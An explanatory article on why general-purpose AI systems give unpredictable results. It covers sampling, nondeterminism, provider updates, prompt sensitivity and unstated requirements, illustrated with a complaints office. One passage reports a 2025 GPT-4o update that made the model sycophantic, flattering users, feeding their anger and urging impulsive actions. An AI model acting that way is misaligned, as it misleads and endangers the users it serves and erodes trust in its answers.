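# Why general-purpose AI systems are hard to predict, and the errors and misuse that follow at work

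## What separates a general-purpose AI system from a task-specific one?

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can attempt many kinds of task, and the user chooses the task each time by writing a prompt. A task-specific system does one job, which its developers chose in advance and tested it on. For example, a spam filter sorts email, and a credit-scoring model estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Both kinds of system use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to examples instead of writing out rules, so both make mistakes that nobody programmed.

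Suppose a complaints office receives a letter in Polish from a customer whose washing machine came eleven days late. Someone has to summarise the letter for the case file, translate it into English, sort it into one of five categories (delivery, billing, faulty product, staff conduct, privacy) and edit a clerk's rough notes into a reply. Ten years ago the office might have bought a translation program, commissioned a classifier for the sorting, and left the summary and the reply to staff. Now a clerk can ask one general-purpose system to do all four tasks.

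### Building a task-specific classifier

Of the four jobs, sorting is the easiest to automate in the older way. The office first decides that every letter will get exactly one of five labels. Staff then label a few thousand old letters by hand, following written rules for hard cases, such as a letter that complains of both a late delivery and a double charge. Developers set some of these letters aside and train a model on the rest. For each training letter, the model produces five probabilities that add up to one. A loss function, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, measures how far off the model was, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that loss. In use, the system returns the label with the highest probability. A common modern version, the fine-tuned encoder, starts from a small language model of the BERT family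 instead of an untrained model, but it too can return only one of the five labels.

The developers then test the classifier on the letters they set aside. If it gets 930 of 1,000 right, the office can expect about 93% accuracy on similar letters, give or take 1.5 percentage points. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that such a test takes almost no extra work, because evaluators reuse the data and the objective from training. They know what to measure and which inputs the system should handle, and a second evaluator can repeat the measurement. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study centred on policing, adds that building these systems was expensive and that labelled data and specialist engineers were scarce, so organisations deployed few systems and auditors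 had some chance of keeping up.

### Building a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, not to perform a specific task of this sort. They collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 is to come next. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answer, the token that did come next. Researchers call this self-supervision, and Wang and colleagues treat it as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models.

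A language model is usually trained with the same negative logarithm loss as the classifier, so in a narrow technical sense it is also a classifier, with 100,000 labels instead of five. The difference comes from running it in a loop. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until it has a whole summary or letter. The model learns to predict text across billions of documents, including reports followed by their summaries and sentences beside their translations. To do this well, it has to learn regularities that also help with summarising and translating.

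After this training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably follow requests. If given a question, it may write another question, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the ability to follow instructions is not inherent to the model, and developers add it with "highly imperfect tools".

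The prompt has to supply everything else. With the older method, the office had to decide what the five categories meant, and what to do with a letter that fits two of them, before it had a working system. A clerk who types "sort this letter into one of our five categories" gets an answer whether or not anyone has decided those things. Wang and colleagues note that giving a task-specific model a new task usually meant rebuilding it from scratch. For a general-purpose model, Relins and Birks put the marginal cost of a new use at "the cost of writing a prompt". This saves a lot of work, but some of that work also served as quality control. The clerk's prompt works without any labelled letters, so the office starts out with no figure like the 93%.

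### The legal definition

General-purpose AI systems have no specific task, which caused a problem for European lawmakers drafting the EU's AI Act. The proposal of April 2021 relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind and describes in instructions and sales material. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, had come out in June 2020 with no intended purpose. Policymakers decided to add provisions for general-purpose AI late in the process, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

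The Act now separates the model from the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A general-purpose AI system is one that is built on such a model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. A model needs further components to become a system, and *Recital 97* gives a user interface as an example, so GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

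The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that it is not feasible to list precisely which tasks a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's abilities take precedence over the amount of computation, so a model trained with ten times that amount is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

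The distinction is harder to draw when a company builds a narrow product on a broad model. Suppose a vendor sells the complaints office a tool that sends each letter to a general-purpose model and shows the clerk one of five categories. According to the European Commission's *Recital 100* page, a system that contains a general-purpose model is itself general-purpose if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. The sorting tool presumably doesn't meet that test. For safety assurance, Relins and Birks would still classify it as general-purpose because, in their view, the model's tendencies carry over into every product built on it, however narrow.

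Both positions have some merit, because they concern different risks. The packaging matters for misuse because it affects what a clerk can ask the tool to do. Whether the tool gives the same letter the same category twice depends largely on the model and on how the vendor runs it.

### Five labels against 10^500 texts

The set of everything a system can produce is its output space. The classifier's output space has five members. For a text of 100 tokens, roughly a short summary, a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 100,000 choices at each position, which gives

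100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible texts.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a trained model assigns them almost no probability, so the practical range is smaller than this figure. Even with only two sensible tokens at each position, there would still be 2^100 possible texts, or about 10^30.

The number of possible outputs matters mainly because it affects how errors can be defined. With five labels, there are 25 combinations of true and assigned category, of which five are correct and 20 are wrong. The office can count how often each combination occurs and decide which errors are most serious. Filing a privacy complaint under delivery, for instance, may be far worse than the reverse. Nobody can list the possible outcomes for summaries in this way. Many different summaries of the Polish letter would be good, so comparing the output with a single reference summary proves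 little. Relins and Birks stress that a bad summary need not contain a false statement, since it can mislead by leaving something out or by giving a minor point too much weight.

Task-specific systems can also fail in surprising ways. The 93% figure holds for letters like the ones in the test. If the company starts selling insurance, it will receive letters about rejected claims that fit none of the five categories. Because the five probabilities must add up to one, the system will still give each of those letters a label, sometimes at high probability. Adding a sixth label for "other" helps mainly with the kinds of unusual letters already in the training data.

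American courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Boine and Rolnick recount that it computed a screening score from a few facts, such as age and number of prior arrests. Some judges and probation officers took the score for a scientific prediction about the individual, and Black defendants had a higher rate of false positives than white defendants in similar situations. The narrow task and small set of possible outputs did not prevent these problems, but they made the fault measurable, because anyone with the scores and the later records of reoffending could calculate the error rate for each group. Relins and Birks concede that narrow systems can be wrong in ways that are hard to anticipate, but they argue that the developers of such systems have decided beforehand what a right answer would be.

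So a fixed output space rules out certain kinds of failure but does not determine how often the others occur. The classifier can misfile the Polish letter, but it has no way to write an unauthorised refund into the reply or a made-up order number into the case file.

### Three senses of "predictable"

Government guidance often describes general-purpose AI systems as less predictable. The Australian Government's *Risks and harms* page, for example, rates them as more prone to unexpected behaviour and misuse than narrow systems, partly because they are less predictable. "Predictable" covers at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

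The simplest form of predictability is repeatability, where the same prompt gives the same output. A clerk who submits the Polish letter to a repeatable system on Monday and again on Tuesday gets the same category both times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran them as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools. The tasks came from two collections, one of general assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service, and every model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero so that the model always picked the most likely token.

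The consistency score is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures both score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A system that fails every time is rightly scored as perfectly consistent, because repeatability is separate from correctness. Consistency was low across all the models, and the smaller ones often matched or beat the larger. The result probably overstates the problem for the complaints office, because agents take many steps and have more chances to diverge than a system writing one summary.

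A system should also give the same result when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. A clerk who writes "summarise this complaint" wants the same thing as a colleague who writes "give me a summary of this complaint". Rabanser and colleagues tested models with five paraphrases of each task and found that they differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. Oddly, most of the models coped well when the researchers made the software tools fail, but many still struggled with a change of phrasing.

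*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for reliability across subtle variations of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.0% for ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter measure. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model also from 2025, scored 83.1% and 40.0%. These results suggest that stability under rewording varies between models much more than ordinary accuracy does.

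The best evidence on current models comes from testing them repeatedly on variants of the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and sampled six answers to each. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on four runs of all four variants, or 16 answers in total, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Even rare errors would cause some of that drop, since a 1% chance of error on each answer would spoil 15% of such groups if the errors were independent. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it failed only on some.

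The test has limited implications for office work. It includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so its scores don't estimate everyday error rates. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images; on text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% under the strict rule. Some variants also change names or details, and with them the correct answer, instead of only rewording the question.

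The remaining sense concerns whether users can foresee which tasks will succeed. People judge one another's competence by extrapolation, assuming that a colleague who can follow a complicated legal argument can also count the items on an invoice. We can examine whether this habit carries over to AI by comparing what people and models find hard. Kelly and colleagues gave both the same kinds of question and found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while counting objects in a picture was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. The questions were written to make models fail, which may exaggerate the reversal, but that effect would have to be large to turn a strong positive correlation into this one.

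A model's failure on one question was also not much help in predicting whether it would fail on the next. Among the twelve best models, in most groups of four variants where a model failed at all, it had trouble with only one variant and solved the other three on all six runs. A clerk who sees the system handle one delivery complaint well or badly therefore doesn't learn much about how it will handle a similar one.

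A system that reliably warned of its own failures would make up for some of this. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. In recent models the ratings had become better calibrated, so that tasks rated at 80% succeeded closer to 80% of the time. For a clerk deciding which outputs to check, it is more useful that the ratings separate successes from failures. They had generally become better at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

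## Why can the same prompt give different answers?

A clerk who asks for a summary of the same letter on Monday and again on Tuesday will usually get two different texts. Most of the difference comes from randomness that developers build in on purpose. Some variation remains even when they switch that randomness off, because of how servers do arithmetic. Over weeks or months, the provider may also change the model or the software around it.

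### Sampling

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, then

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + … + e^(z_V/T)),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is the temperature. The system then draws one token at random, so a token with a probability of 30% comes up in about 30% of draws. This step is sampling.

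Suppose the summary so far reads "The washing machine arrived", and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next. Their probabilities depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | "late" | "eleven" | "after" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

A low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one brings the probabilities closer together, but their order stays the same. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, two runs pick the same one 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Each later token depends on the text so far, so one early difference can change the rest of the summary.

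In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, about 99% of the outputs were distinct.

An office can't always lower a model's temperature setting. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released in April and May 2026, return an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. The thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum includes a similar error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1.

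### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different text when it should give the same text every time. The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model needs billions of additions for each token.

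*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, argues that answers vary mainly because servers process requests from many users together, in batches. Batching makes better use of the chips, but the number of requests affects how the server divides up the sums. With a small batch, for instance, the software may split one long sum between several processor cores and then add up the partial totals. Engineers had often blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

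The clerk's letter might share a batch with three other requests on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the scores very slightly, though nothing from the other requests gets into the summary. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a shift of 0.0011 from the first to the second reverses their order, and the system writes the other word.

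To see how often this happens, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct responses, each 1,000 tokens long. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

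The fix slows the system. In a test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42. Thinking Machines attributes much of the remaining gap to a component that nobody had yet optimised. Only the server's operator can apply the fix, so an office that uses a hosted model depends on its provider to do it.

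The noise affects some tokens more than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions through small open models 50 times per setting and recorded the token probabilities as well as the text. The noise was substantial for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and almost absent near 0 or 1. This pattern follows from the softmax formula. At a temperature of 1, a small change δ in a token's score moves its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.04, a token at 0.5 moves by 0.01, while a token at 0.99 moves by 0.0004. Many tokens, such as the one that completes a half-written word, have a probability near 1, so the noise hardly ever affects them.

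The pattern was similar across four kinds of chip and models of very different sizes, although larger batches produced more noise. The largest model had 12 billion parameters and every model ran on a single chip, so the results may not carry over exactly to large commercial systems.

Fu and colleagues also argue that the noise can substantially affect text at temperatures above zero. The clerk is unlikely to notice this effect among the differences that random sampling already causes. If noise raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, it changes about one draw in 100, whereas two ordinary draws between equally likely tokens differ half the time.

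Over a long text, however, even rare disagreements can make two runs unlikely to match. Suppose two runs agree at each of 500 choices with probability 0.99, independently of the other choices. The probability that they match throughout is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With ten choices, it would be about 90%. The most common Feynman text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random matched less than 8% of the time, even though agreement averaged more than 99.5% per token. A system that returns only a category has far fewer chances to diverge than one that writes a summary.

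Nicholson also tested temperature zero, where 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs and 9% of Llama's were distinct. If every run had produced the same text, the figure would have been 3% to 5%, because that text would still count as one distinct output in 20 or 30 runs. Nicholson ran Llama on one request at a time, so batching can't explain Llama's variation. Either there was another cause or the set-up was less controlled than it appeared.

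### Changed wording and changed meaning

Counts of distinct texts treat every difference alike. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. The complaints office doesn't care whether the summary says the machine arrived "eleven days late" or "11 days after the agreed date", but it may care a good deal whether the customer "wants a refund" or "asks whether a refund is possible". Measures of word overlap can't separate harmless differences from important ones, as Nicholson acknowledges. A harmless paraphrase lowers the score, while an added "not" barely affects it.

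Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in written instructions, a task where differences in content are easier to see. Sarkar repeated each request two to five times and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items across the two, so two lists of ten items that share eight score 8/12, or 0.67. The models' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, even though the instructions marked most of the rules explicitly and the models mainly had to copy them.

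In about half of the disagreements, the lists had different numbers or kinds of items. Only 19% of the disagreements were just about the items' names. Sarkar then gave eleven models real documents without any marked rules, and the average overlap was 0.22. Adjusting for different naming styles raised it only to 0.25. Some of the remaining differences may be synonyms, which the adjustment doesn't catch, and the score for one of the eight models rests on just three documents. Still, rephrasing probably doesn't explain all of the differences. A clerk who asks twice for a list of the customer's demands could plausibly get a demand on one list that is missing from the other.

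### Changes by the provider

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Anyone who used GPT-4o throughout that week therefore used several different systems under the same name.

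OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It expected the effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. Such updates were fairly routine, as the company had made five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

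Behaviour can also change while the model itself stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from users to three changes in the surrounding software in March and April 2026:

- On March 4, to reduce waiting times, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive.
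- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. They affected Claude Code, a kit for building agents, and the Claude Cowork product, but not developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Each change reached different users at different times, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty with three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025.

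Ordinary variation makes real changes harder to notice. If the summaries get worse one week, the clerk may have got a few bad ones by chance, or the provider may have changed something. Outside researchers have the same problem. Sarkar notes that if a provider silently revised a model under the same name, the effect on the study's results would look just like run-to-run variation.

Developers can sometimes avoid silent updates by choosing a dated version of a model, but providers eventually withdraw these versions. Anthropic retired four older Claude models between January and April 2026, after which requests to them returned an error. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison became unavailable within ten weeks of the measurements. Moving to a successor can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns developers that a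 request that doesn't set a reasoning effort level now runs at medium, whereas the previous model, Opus 5, ran it at high.

Such changes can be hard to interpret. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The paper's first version tested only primes and reported a large drop in accuracy. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also tested composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the reply concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence of lost ability.

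Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The reply excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were easy to recognise because they were even or ended in 5. Both sides agreed that the model's behaviour had changed within three months, and AI as Normal Technology pointed out that such a change alone can break a procedure that used to work.

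### Repeatable errors

An office might run each prompt several times and trust an answer that recurs. This helps with errors that vary between runs, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. In Sarkar's study, the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more repeatable than the smaller (0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the marked rules (84% against 94%).

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by stated criteria, running each task ten times per model. One task asked for the top 20 among borderline genes. Each model made the same selection every time, but the overlap with a standard statistical program's selection was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude. If both lists contained 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means that GPT-5.2 and the program had five in common.

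On another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, and invented names recurred from run to run. It also scored zero on the easiest task, which only required filtering one column by a threshold, so the table may not have reached the model correctly. GPT-5.2 did the easy filtering perfectly but then gave the same wrong list of borderline genes ten times, which a fault of that kind wouldn't explain.

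## Why do wording and unstated requirements change the result?

A clerk who types "summarise this letter for the manager" may get a noticeably different summary from a colleague who types "give the manager a quick overview of this complaint". Some of the difference comes from the wording, because a language model computes its output from the exact tokens in the prompt. Researchers call this effect of wording prompt sensitivity. The rest comes from requirements that neither of them stated, such as the summary's length or whether it should mention the refund. A prompt that omits such requirements is underspecified.

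### Measuring the effect of wording

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by writing several prompts with the same meaning, running each on the same test questions and comparing the scores. Suppose the complaints office tries five wordings of its sorting prompt on 100 letters and gets 91, 90, 88, 84 and 77 of them right. The average is 86, the range is 14 points, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 5 points.

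Two wordings of a prompt can have similar accuracy and still get different letters wrong. If each got 90 of 100 letters right and they had no errors in common, the choice of wording would decide the outcome for 20 letters.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the early work, which made very small changes to prompts. Sclar and colleagues, who developed the FormatSpread method, varied only features such as capital letters, spacing and numbering style, and found that scores varied significantly regardless of the model's size. Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which models scored highest.

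Kostić and colleagues tested changes in vocabulary and sentence structure separately. They had a language model rewrite test questions by either substituting synonyms or rearranging the sentences, for instance from active to passive. They then tested 23 models at temperature zero. On MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and rearrangement by 1.64. GPT-5-mini, which got 80.0% of the original questions right, lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with rearrangement. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

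The figure for synonyms probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew his theory hesitate. The synonyms were also in the questions and answer options themselves, so the result applies more to how customers phrase their letters than to how clerks phrase their requests. On a set of open-ended clinical questions, synonyms significantly lowered the scores of only nine of the 23 models, but the set had just 135 questions, so small effects could easily have gone undetected.

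*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in tests of older general models, such as GPT-3.5, and specialised medical ones. The models mostly handled synonyms but often failed when sentences were in a different order. One example describes a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original prompt, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the requested answer format. With synonyms, it got the diagnosis right but the format wrong. With the sentences rearranged, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs, which would need different treatment.

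The studies used different models and different ways of rewriting, so it's hard to say which kind of change matters more in general. They also share the weakness that automatic rewriting often changes the meaning slightly, and a model should respond to a change of meaning. For example, one of Alkaeed's synonym swaps replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope".

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features that make a prompt stable. Across 132,000 prompt variants, they found that prompts with higher average performance also had lower variance. The more stable prompts tended to use specialist terms from the field and state explicitly what to do. A tool that rewrote prompts along these lines cut the variance in code generation by 40.7%.

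Part of the link between performance and stability may be arithmetic. If scores run from 0 to 1 and have an average of m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m). That limit is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.95, so the scores of a prompt that nearly always works can't vary much. Specific wording is sensible either way, because a clerk's request to "list each remedy the customer requests" leaves less to interpretation than "tell me what they're after".

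Prompt sensitivity has not disappeared from the newest models, as Rabanser and colleagues' paraphrase tests showed.

### How a model represents similar prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the next layer works. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the model then gives to a particular next token. If the hidden states are close together, then approximately

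|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

where g is the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space, so ‖h₁ − h₀‖ is the distance between the two hidden states. If the right-hand side were 0.1, the two probabilities would be within about 10% of each other. A large right-hand side allows them to differ much more, though it doesn't force them to.

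Liu and Chu found that in an image classifier, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers, which made them easier to label alike. They expected a language model to do something similar with prompts that mean the same thing, but in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance between such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of gradient and distance still rose. When the researchers forced the two prompts' hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell.

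They also compared 12 prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each question, on 500 questions per dataset. The choice of template typically affected the model's scores for possible next tokens more than the choice of question did.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The formula is an approximation for hidden states that are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too large for it to be accurate. Making the hidden states equal also removes most of the information that later layers could use to distinguish the prompts, so we would expect sensitivity to fall. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters.

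Language models also learn to distinguish such prompts because differences of style help them predict what comes next. In their training text, a request to "kindly provide a synopsis" tends to get a different sort of reply than "what's the gist?" An image classifier, by contrast, learns to ignore differences between pictures of cats.

Some apparent paraphrases also change the task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on the same material with prompts that emphasised different things, such as looking for evidence that supported a claim or for evidence that contradicted it. The emphasis measurably changed both the models' judgements and the evidence they selected. A clerk who asks "does the customer have grounds for a refund?" and a colleague who asks "is there any reason to refuse a refund?" may think they are asking the same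 question, but the first directs the model towards reasons to give the refund and the second towards reasons to refuse it.

### Requirements left unstated

Even a perfectly stable model would have to guess what to do with "summarise this letter for the manager". The request leaves open whether the summary should include the order number, the price, the dates or the customer's name. It also leaves open whether the summary should mention earlier phone calls, describe the customer's tone, quote the letter, point out a threat of legal action, recommend a response or fit on one screen. These ten yes-or-no choices allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Each is an acceptable reading of the request, but the manager may be happy with only a few. A new employee would face the same choices but could ask, or learn from corrections to the first few summaries.

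In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. The three tasks were explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors. At least one human annotator considered each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all of them. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models.

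In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share depended heavily on the kind of requirement. It was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a short overview, probably because developers train models to follow common conventions. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about bad weather, it was 22.9%. Many of a complaints office's requirements are conditional. For example, a summary should mention any threat of legal action, but a clerk who has tried the prompt on ten letters without one won't have seen whether it does.

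People also seem bad at judging which requirements they need to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when those requirements were left out, so much of the developers' effort had gone into instructions that these models didn't need.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement can also stop meeting it when the prompt or the model changes. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt stated, performance on the unstated ones varied more than twice as much as performance on the stated ones. When they compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy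 to skim. An office that had always got skimmable text without asking for it would have had no instruction in its prompt requiring it.

Stating every requirement in the prompt helps only up to a point. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed 19, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. If failures were independent, an output with an 85% chance of meeting each of the 19 requirements would meet all of them only about 5% of the time. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. A program that searched for the most useful subset of requirements to state raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

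This search needs an automatic check for every requirement, which is a lot of work for an office that just wants summaries. A clerk can approximate the search by stating the requirements that apply only under certain conditions or are specific to the office, and leaving out generic ones such as "write clearly".

Missing instructions can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies of sensitivity used minimal prompts, which contain the text to be classified but not the task or the available labels. A model that receives only a film review may continue the review instead of classifying it. To get a label, researchers often compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If both words are unlikely, with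 probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 for example, a trivial change in wording can reverse their order.

Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten full ones, which stated the task and the permitted labels. They used seven datasets and models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, all at temperature zero. On multiple-choice questions, the spread between wordings averaged 20–30% for the minimal prompts and 2–3% for the full ones. Average accuracy rose by only about 3%, so full instructions mainly made the results more consistent.

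Instructions alone did not remove the problem. On a dataset of news articles, every model did worse with full instructions than with minimal prompts, and in several cases the spread also grew. Some of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the result. Adding two worked examples for each label to the prompt helped most consistently, especially with models that had been trained to follow instructions. The complaints office could do this by pasting in ten old letters, two for each of its five categories, with the correct label on each. Examples can show the model how to handle cases that nobody thought to write instructions for, such as a letter about both a late delivery and a double charge.

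### A flaw in the models or in the tests?

These results raise the possibility that prompt sensitivity comes mostly from bad experiments. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Flaw or Artifact?*, using evidence about scoring. Many studies mark answers by looking for an exact string or by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, a rigid scoring program may mark it wrong. Rewording the prompt changes how the model phrases its answers, and the program records this as a change in accuracy.

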